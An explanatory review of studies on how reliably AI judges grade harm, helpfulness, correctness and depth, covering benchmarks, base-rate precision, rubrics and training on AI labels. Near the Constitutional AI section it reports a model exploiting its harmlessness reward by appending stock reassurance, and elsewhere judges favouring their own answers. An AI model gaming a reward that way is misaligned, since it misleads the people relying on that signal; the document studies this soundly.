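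In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs this kind of test on any judge. The tool rewrites benchmark answers, either changing only the layout or wording or altering the answer so that the correct label reverses. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

On average, the judges gave the expected verdict 65% of the time on HarmBench and 70% on FORTRESS, two harm benchmarks with yes-or-no labels. On school essays, which they graded from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score 48% of the time. But a random guess is right half the time with two labels and a sixth of the time with six possible scores.

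On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect grading scores 100%, the judges scored 30% on HarmBench, 41% on FORTRESS and 37% on the essays. The sets of tests differed slightly across the three benchmarks, but these figures don't suggest that judges are generally better at grading harm.

When a rewrite reversed the correct label, the judges were right 63% of the time on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS, which is no better than guessing. Each test had only about ten answers, so one verdict could move a judge's score by as much as ten percentage points. A language model wrote the rewrites. Human reviewers accepted them all, but if any failed to reverse the label, judges would have been marked wrong for correct verdicts.

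Judges had different weaknesses on transcripts of AI agents carrying out long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed 5 of 16 transcripts edited to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2, but wrongly flagged 4 of 16 that followed the rules.

### Empty promises and useful harm

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can tell a harmful answer from one that only sounds harmful. It defines an answer to a dangerous request as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out.

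The benchmark pairs each request with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Some of the harmless answers refuse, and others are about something else, repeat the request or promise to help without providing anything. For each harmless answer, a judge gets credit if it gives all four harmful answers a higher harm score. If the harmless answer is off topic or useless, the judge gets half credit for a tie with the lowest-scoring harmful answer. A judge that called every answer harmful would therefore score 0.5 on those answers.

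The first four rows of the table show GPT-4o with grading prompts from earlier research. The last two show the researchers' attempts to improve on them.

| Judge | Refusals | Off-topic answers | Repeated requests | Empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JailbreakBench prompt | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o, PAIR prompt | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.928 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning study prompt | 0.993 | 0.430 | 0.321 | 0.128 |
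| GPT-4o, StrongREJECT prompt | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o, new prompt | 0.949 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.679 |
| Trained 7B judge | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.936 | 0.967 |

GPT-4o reliably separated refusals from harmful answers with every prompt, but it did much worse on empty promises. With the PAIR prompt, it rated the empty promise above at least one of the four harmful answers in more than 80% of cases.

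The JailbreakBench prompt tells the judge to treat an answer as safe if it agrees to a request but contains no harmful content. GPT-4o still gave these answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. It gave the maximum score to a single sentence that promised a guide to stealing a neighbour's puppy but contained no guide. An answer that described how thieves take pets scored 0.667. The judge seems to have treated the agreement itself as harmful.

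ROUGE, a crude measure, counts how many words of a known harmful answer also appear in the answer under test. Its best version scored 0.823 on the whole benchmark, compared with 0.750 for the best of the four older prompts. It scored 0.976 on empty promises, because these are short and share few words with a full answer. But ROUGE requires a harmful answer for comparison, which a developer usually won't have for a new request.

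Spelling out the three criteria in a new prompt raised GPT-4o's score on empty promises only to 0.679. Training worked better, with a small model from Alibaba reaching 0.967 after 300 examples, two-thirds of which had labels based on ROUGE. But on HarmBench's answers, its judgments matched the human labels 82.9% of the time, barely more than the 82.5% for HarmBench's own judge. The improvement would hardly show on a standard test with few empty promises.

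The third criterion, usefulness, is a form of helpfulness. A judge may quickly see whether a model complied with a dangerous request, but to grade how harmful the answer is, it has to estimate how much the answer would help someone with bad aims. That depends on whether the instructions are correct, complete and specific. A judge therefore can't grade the harm of a chemical recipe without knowing enough chemistry to tell whether the recipe would work.

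The advantage judges have in grading harm rather than helpfulness should therefore shrink when they rank answers that all comply with the request, and shrink further when the subject is technical. BeaverTails fits the first prediction, because its crowdworkers agreed no more on which answers were less harmful than on which were more helpful.

A model can also get a better harm score because its writing has got worse overall. Li, Hou and colleagues tried to make a model safer by adjusting its internal activity while it generated text. One version cut the share of unsafe outputs from 80% to 15% on a set of 20 prompts, but the researchers found that the text had become repetitive or off topic. The judge may well have been right that this text was harmless, but its score alone would have made a broken model look like the best result.

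### Rare harm in deployment

Most tests of harm judges contain many harmful answers, but a deployed product may produce very few. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge is 99% accurate on both harmful and harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless answers, or 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags, about 9%, are right.

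This share of correct flags is the judge's precision. In general,

precision = hr / (hr + f(1 − h))

Here h is the share of answers that are harmful, r is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Throughout the table, r is 99% and f is 1%.

| Harmful answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
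| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. If 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, a judge that was 94% accurate on both harmful and harmless answers, close to the agreement rate in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, would be right in only 1.5% of its flags. Real data from *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) show the same problem. Automated judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, about 7.8 times as many as people found harmful.

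MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, had the same problem with its own judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled crisis, a false claim or shallow reasoning. They check answers after the fact and send failures to human analysts, while a separate system handles live moderation.

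Over six months, the company's evaluators reported about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second AI judge did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, though the answers had not become less accurate.

The team made three changes:

- They ran most evaluators several times on each answer and raised a flag only if every run found a failure.
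- They chose a judge model separately for each evaluator.
- They rewrote many rubrics so that an answer failed only if the fault was unambiguous or ran through the whole answer.

Repeated runs help only if the false alarms are partly random. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its errors were independent from run to run, all three of three runs would flag only one harmless answer in a million. But if a tenth of those false alarms came from misreadings that the judge repeats every time, all three runs would flag about 1 harmless answer in 1,000. If harmful answers were equally rare, only about half of the answers flagged by all three runs would be harmful.

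On a test set of 2,482 artificial cases, the changes cut flags from 4,002 to 88. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision went from 0.6% to 48.9%. The two precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same cases, so precision may be lower on new ones.

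The improvement is also weak evidence about harm, because 30 of the 43 correct flags were for answers that were malformed or cut off. Without the two evaluators that raised those 30 flags, only 13 of the remaining 58 flags were right, or 22%.

Before the changes, most of the false alarms came from judges of quality. The judge for shallow reasoning flagged 54.7% of the cases and the one for AI-style writing flagged 43.7%, while the one for student safety flagged 1.4%. Much of this difference came from where each rubric set its threshold, so it doesn't strongly support the common view that harm is easier to grade. Almost any answer could go deeper, so a strict rubric for shallow reasoning will flag most of them. After the changes, the judge for shallow reasoning flagged 0.12% of the cases, fewer than the 0.24% flagged by the judge for student safety.

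Stricter conditions for a flag can also hide real failures. As a safeguard, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 severe cases, and the final evaluators caught them all. But these cases were meant to be unmistakable, so they don't show how many borderline failures the evaluators now miss. An evaluator that required all three runs to flag an answer could miss a harmful one because of a single lenient verdict. The researchers accept that risk for a queue of cases to review later, but say the rule would be wrong for live moderation.

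Five other evaluators checked whether answers followed instructions, but none became precise enough to use. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of cases. Each had to check an answer against a long list of instructions that changed with every conversation, and a fixed rubric couldn't anticipate them all.

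## Tests of judges of helpfulness, correctness and depth

An AI judge of quality may lack the knowledge to identify the right answer, may reward an answer for looking good, or may miss what an expert would notice. The most informative tests isolate one of these failures, usually by changing the information given to the judge or by editing one aspect of the answer.

### Grading with and without an answer key

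Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions on finance, math and reasoning. Three analysts marked each answer, and any error made the whole answer wrong. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the analysts, measured by kappa, when grading one answer at a time.

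| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Judge had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge had answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a reference, both judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A human reference removed all or nearly all of this difference. Each row uses the same questions, answers and labels, so the rise in GPT-4o's kappa from 0.21 to 0.67 can't be due to easier questions. The figures with a human reference may be slightly too high, because the analysts had the same references when they marked the answers, and they and the judge would probably both follow any mistake in a reference.

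A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a correct reference answer. In pairwise comparisons, giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had got wrong.

A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had checked them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 for no reference. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the math and reasoning sections of MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

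Comparing questions a judge can and can't solve is less informative when the reference stays the same. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges grade answers from three weaker models. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it could answer and 35% on the rest. But F1 here treats right answers as the thing to detect, so a judge that accepted every answer would score

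F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of answers that are right. If 80% were right on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones, this undiscriminating judge would score 89% and 33%, almost the same as Gemini. The real judges did lean towards acceptance. On average, each marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were. Lin and colleagues conclude that the mix of right and wrong answers affected the scores more than the judge's ability to solve the question did. The comparison by Krumdick and colleagues avoids this problem because only the reference changes.

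Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in other judges across three languages. In some settings, adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human ones.

### How far stronger models have closed the gap

Older judges sometimes ignored the answer key they were given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones, such as an unrelated person in place of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. The judge only had to check whether an answer matched the key. On science questions with randomly swapped keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new key. The drop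 almost disappeared when the swapped key agreed with the judge's own answer. Similarly, some judges of harm kept using their own definition of harm despite their instructions.

This problem is largely gone in newer models. In the same test, GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% when the keys were swapped. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. With swapped keys, a version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons at length scored 85.2%, while one that doesn't scored 49.3%. The improvement matters wherever the right answer has changed since the judge was trained.

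A reference solution can also make a strong judge unnecessary. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges Olympiad problems, reference solutions and candidate proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model, had a kappa of 0.72 with human graders on whether a proof should pass. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.68 and cost about 100 times as much. Grayzel cites earlier research that found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than the best ones when grading without a reference solution. In Grayzel's tests, the frontier judges were still better at ranking proofs by quality.

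A kappa of about 0.7 is still far from perfect agreement, even though the judge has the reference solution. A valid proof can differ from the reference, so the judge has to follow the argument and find any gaps. On one topic in *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory proofs, human experts attributed errors mostly to hallucinations, while the AI judge attributed them mostly to the choice of algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble noticing subtle definitional errors in long proofs.

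In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that a gap remains. They asked six systems 755 questions about solar cells, such as the median performance of a group of devices, and computed the right answers from 45,441 experimental records. Of the 4,530 answers the systems gave, 20.4% were right. The judges graded them with the answer key, with up to eight retrieved passages and any database queries the system had run, or with only the question and answer.

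| Judge | What the judge saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages and queries | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages and queries | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
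| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 graded almost perfectly with the answer key, but the passages hardly helped it, because eight passages aren't enough to determine the median of hundreds of records. This is an extreme case, since no amount of reasoning could answer such questions. The result suggests that by late 2026 the strongest judges had closed most of the gap on questions they could answer by reasoning, as their JudgeBench scores also indicate, but not on questions that depend on facts they don't have.

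A developer could easily miss these errors. With the passages, Claude estimated that 20.8% of the answers were right, close to the true 20.4%, but it had rejected a third of the right answers and accepted a similar number of wrong ones.

### When a reference makes grading worse

When a request has many good answers, as most requests for help do, a reference answer can mislead the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. Judges did much better when they were shown the original article. Showing them a correct summary instead was no better than showing them nothing. Balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty and sound items) was 0.552 with the correct summary and 0.565 with nothing. When judges had both the article and the correct summary, the summary removed 82% of the gain in precision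 from the article.

The judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. Only 32 of their 81 predictions met the thresholds they had set in advance, so the exact size of these effects is less certain than their direction. But the finding limits where a reference answer, the best remedy for errors of correctness, can be used. To grade advice, explanation or writing, a judge needs the material the answer should be consistent with, because it can't tell from one good answer which others are good.

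### Style in place of substance

A judge can see an answer's style at once but has to work to check its substance. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied whether judges base their preferences mainly on style. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. They asked each judge for an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. Across four judges, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

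A correlation this high doesn't prove that style caused the overall scores. The judge gave all its verdicts in response to one prompt, so its general impression of the answer could have shaped them all. The correlation for safety is lower partly because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

A second experiment gives better evidence because Feuer and colleagues altered all of their best-scoring model's answers in one respect, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

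| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalised an unpleasant tone far more than a major factual error. But sarcasm runs through a whole answer, while the false fact may occupy one sentence, and the judge may have missed the error rather than noticed it and given it little weight. Compression can also remove useful content, so the 63% isn't purely a penalty for style.

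*JudgeProfile* is a larger study of what drives judges' preferences. Its 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as depth, warmth and factual accuracy. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its verdicts on the attributes. An attribute with a large weight strongly predicts the choice when the other attributes are held fixed.

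All 19 judges in the main analysis gave positive weight to correctness and to the quality of an answer's strategy, so their choices don't depend on style alone. They differed in what else they rewarded. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more to following instructions.

Length predicts the preferred answer well in some datasets and poorly in others. Choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from an AI's preferences, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, which come from benchmark criteria. The two datasets also contain different kinds of answer pairs, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the gap.

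### What the figures for depth measure

*JudgeProfile* also reports high agreement on depth and detail. For each attribute, the judge only had to pick the answer with more of it, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean that judges grade these qualities well. The table shows how often two judges picked the same answer, excluding any verdict that changed when the answers swapped places. The last column shows the share of comparisons that remained.

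| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when the judges preferred different answers overall | Comparisons counted, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% | 56% |
| Technicality | 96.5% | 95.6% | 32% |
| Detail | 95.5% | 94.2% | 56% |
| Harmfulness | 94.6% | 94.0% | 6% |
| Depth | 94.0% | 91.8% | 48% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% | 22% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% | 25% |
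| Elaboration | 85.1% | 83.5% | 49% |

The 94.0% for depth measures agreement between judges, not accuracy, because nobody established which answer was deeper. A deeper answer also isn't necessarily better. The judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found one plan more specific and all 18 with a consistent verdict found the other more insightful.

The figures also depend on leaving out inconsistent verdicts. When the researchers used each judge's first verdict on every attribute, average agreement was 76.5%, about the same as for overall preferences.

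Across all pairs, agreement on harmfulness and agreement on correctness differ by only about three points, which is weak support for the common view that harm is easier to grade. The gap is much larger in the middle column, with 94.0% agreement on harmfulness and 66.4% on correctness. But two judges who disagree about which answer is correct will often prefer different answers overall, so disputes about correctness are overrepresented in this column. The harmfulness figure also rests on just 6% of comparisons, probably the obvious ones.

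Judges may agree on depth because its usual signs are easy to see. Deep answers tend to be long and to contain technical terms, figures and qualifications, since someone who understands a subject has more to say about it. But a writer can add all of these without understanding the subject, so an answer can win a comparison of detail just by containing more material. An answer about the fall of the Roman Republic could name ten generals and run to 2,000 words without explaining why soldiers followed their generals against the Senate. To notice what is missing, a judge has to work out what a good explanation would contain and look for it.

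Technical precision may have a similar effect. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, when Claude Opus 5.5 judged without the answer key, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched text. A summary of a database result may look authoritative even when the query was wrong. When the judge could read the queries, it caught mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers.

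*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, checks for this kind of error. With each set of essays, its three judges also receive an answer that merely repeats the facts of the case and a model solution to a different case. Both look like legal writing, and the model solution contains expert reasoning about the wrong dispute. A judge that gave either a good mark would be rewarding the appearance of legal analysis.

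### Comparisons with experts

Experts disagree about depth too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6. The examiner who gave a 1 objected that the essay omitted the decisive provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. All three AI judges noticed the omission but gave it less weight and found the reasoning acceptable.

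The judges agreed closely on a compromise, with an average mark of 5.7, but none of the examiners gave a mark between 1 and 7. The examiners' average was 5.3, so comparing only the averages would make the judges look accurate. One essay can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to report experts' individual marks alongside their average.

In a larger comparison, human raters did clearly better than AI judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English. Gemini, the best of the prompted judges, gave exactly the right score 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the human raters. Near misses counted as errors for both. Even counting a score as correct whenever at least one judge got it right would not have reached the human figure.

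*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) also found that AI grades differed substantially from expert grades on an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models that took the exam were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the result may not apply to current judges.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the graders' rubric. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

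These tests measured how well models do the work, not how well they judge it. But if judges grade worse on questions they can't answer, a model that falls short of a professional standard may also struggle to tell whether someone else's work meets it. The tasks and standards come from one organisation, so the results may differ elsewhere.

Judges can also favour their own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. A human-written reference reduced the difference, which suggests that some of the preference comes from missing knowledge. The same could happen with depth. A model that leaves out a report's main finding because it doesn't see why the finding matters probably won't penalise the omission when it grades its own report.

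*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes research linking the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it. A judge may therefore also prefer text from another company's model if the two models learned to write in a similar way.

### What rubrics gain and lose

The main remedy is a rubric, which replaces one broad question about quality with a list of narrow ones. A judge might check whether advice about chest pain tells the user to call an ambulance and whether it asks about other symptoms, instead of rating the advice from 1 to 10. Each item is a yes-or-no question that takes little checking, so grading quality becomes more like detecting overt harm. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote.

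The gains from using a rubric can be small. *JudgeProfile* gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels in the training data. Agreement with the labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, for example from 70.8% to 73.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. *JudgeProfile* also kept each judge's existing verdicts on the same six attributes and learned from the labels how much each attribute should count. This raised agreement by 2.5 to 4.8 points, so a judge given a rubric may still combine its items badly.

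More structured grading can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate overall. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure for mathematical proofs that cut one judge's false passes by a factor of up to 2.5. The judge also rejected more valid written proofs, and its overall agreement with people on written proofs didn't rise. On solutions written as code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. Rejecting more valid proofs may be acceptable if passing a wrong one would do more damage.

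Judges can make the same mistakes as each other even when rubric items are clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

A rubric can be precise and still leave out what matters. Suppose an expert's overall score is the sum of a part that the rubric covers and a part that it omits, and the two parts are uncorrelated. Even a judge that applied every item perfectly would have a correlation with the expert of only

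r = √c

where c is the share of the variation in the expert's scores that comes from the covered part. If the rubric covers half of that variation, the correlation can't exceed 0.71. If it covers a quarter, the limit is 0.50. The limit is higher when answers that do well on the listed items also tend to do well on the rest. Agreement on individual items reveals none of this, because it measures only how reliably the judge applies the list.

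An incomplete list can also make a judge miss faults it would otherwise find. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date when they also have a record to check it against. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults that they had caught before. When told that the record was incomplete, or that it was less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed, and Claude caught seven of its eight. Gemma, a smaller open model, still caught at most 5 of 24 faults. The test didn't use rubrics, but it suggests that an easy precaution is to tell the judge that the list may be incomplete and that it should report serious faults outside it.

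A total score can hide the importance of a missing item. A research report might satisfy 80% of a rubric and still be unusable because it gets the main finding wrong. The developer can give that item more weight or make it a condition for passing, but must first decide how much it matters. The Thai examiners disagreed about how much the good-faith exception mattered. A rubric could have made every judge check for it, but someone would still have had to choose between a mark of 1 and 7 for an answer that left it out.

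Writing a good rubric may take as much expertise as grading the answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) presents a grading method that needs both a mark scheme and a reference solution. Olympiad organisers produce both along with the problems, but a reviewer of a new theorem has neither. The paper says that how to write a high-quality mark scheme without a solution is an open problem.

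## Training models on AI judgments of harm and helpfulness

Training a model on a judge's verdicts tests the judge in a way that checking the verdicts one by one can't. Random mistakes in thousands of labels tend to cancel out, while a mistake the judge makes every time teaches the trained model something false. Several early studies, from 2022 to 2024, trained models on AI labels for harm, helpfulness or both. Their models are long superseded, so the results reveal little about how well current judges perform, but they still help show how errors in labels affect what a model learns.

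### Constitutional AI

In 2022, the usual way to train a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harm.

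The first stage starts from a model that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers prompted the same model to criticise its answer under one of 16 written principles, and the critique it produced was that hacking invades privacy and may be illegal. Another prompt told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, then trained a fresh model on the revisions together with helpful answers to ordinary questions. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision still removed most of the harm.

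In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read both answers along with a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one, and chose one. Bai and colleagues used the probability it gave each answer as the label, which worked much better than recording only the winner. They combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

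Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels for both goals. But this doesn't prove that the AI recognised harm better than people did, because the two sets of labels followed different rules. The human labels came from an earlier project where people were asked only to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded flat refusals. Some of the AI's principles discouraged preachy or overreactive answers, and crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive one, so the AI labels were closer to the standard used in that test.

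Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness by choice, not because they had found that AI couldn't grade it. In a footnote, they write that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both goals, but left out human labels for harm to demonstrate the technique. They expected that a model could learn to be helpful without human feedback too, and left that for later work. The division between the two goals wasn't strict, since one of the principles for the AI labels was to choose the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response.

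"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" based its case for AI labels mainly on a test of 438 pairs of answers, in which models had to pick the answer already known to be better. About half the pairs came from an older set, and the rest were harder and mostly tested subtle harm. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned before answering. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the pairs covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, so the overall score doesn't show which was easiest to judge.

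A separate test of harm alone used 254 conversations that two people had both given the lowest possible harm score or both given the highest. Accuracy again rose with model size, so larger models got better at telling extreme cases apart, which is the easiest form of harm detection.

The model could also exploit its reward for harmlessness. After too much training, it added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

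Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), used a 175-billion-parameter model and replaced the list of principles with roughly one, to do what is best for humanity. A reward model trained on the resulting AI labels detected conventional harm better than one trained on human labels. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, so the follow-up couldn't test whether AI labels would have worked as well for helpfulness.

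### AI and human labels side by side

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels, training separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family to produce the AI labels and trained the smallest. The prompts and human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 preference data.

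With a basic prompt, the AI labels matched the human ones on 67.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 69.4% of the harmlessness pairs. With the best prompt for each task, they matched on 69.1% and 72.1%. The researchers used only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, so chance could explain the gap with the basic prompt. Adding two worked examples to that prompt raised agreement on harmlessness to 72.1% but lowered it on helpfulness to 66.8%. The examples may have shown the labeller what Anthropic's crowdworkers counted as harmful.

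Although the labels were almost equally accurate, training on AI feedback beat training on human feedback only on harmlessness. Human evaluators marked 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback, and 64% before either. On helpfulness, the two did about equally well. Evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the original model 63% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 64% of the time.

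Much of this contrast comes from the measures. Evaluators labelled each answer harmful or harmless, but they ranked answers against each other for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues chose the yes-or-no measure for harm because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. The two results can be put on roughly the same scale by imagining a comparison in which a harmless answer beats a harmful one and all other pairs count as half a win for each side. The first model's win rate is then

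w = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a and b are the shares of harmless answers from the two models. The table applies this to the harmlessness results.

| Comparison | Helpfulness, measured win rate | Harmlessness, converted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against no feedback | 63% | 62% |
| Human feedback against no feedback | 64% | 56% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 56% |

On this scale, AI feedback improved harmlessness and helpfulness about equally, while human feedback improved harmlessness surprisingly little. The conversion is rough, since evaluators might have preferred one harmless answer to another. But it suggests that AI feedback outperformed human feedback on harmlessness because the human labels were poor, not because the AI was unusually good at judging harm.

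Chehbouni and colleagues found independent evidence against those human labels: many of the answers that crowdworkers had picked as less harmful were still harmful. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to score one harmful answer above another, while the final evaluators wanted answers that were not harmful at all.

Faulty human labels also make it hard to interpret agreement. If people pick the truly better answer with probability q and the AI does so with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

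qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose people are right on 75% of harmlessness pairs and 85% of helpfulness pairs. If the AI agrees with them on 70% of each, it is right on 90% of the harmlessness pairs but only 79% of the helpfulness pairs. Nobody has measured q for these data, but the example shows that the AI's accuracy can differ greatly between the two even when its agreement with people is the same.

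Lee and colleagues also tested each reward model on human preferences it hadn't seen. On helpfulness, the model trained on human labels was right 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%. On harmlessness, they were right 72.1% and 69.7% of the time. Using AI labels therefore lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on helpfulness but only 2.4 on harmlessness, which fits the common view that AI grades harm better. Despite the larger drop, AI feedback tied with human feedback on helpfulness, so a reward model's accuracy on crowdworkers' preferences did not predict well how the model trained with it would do.

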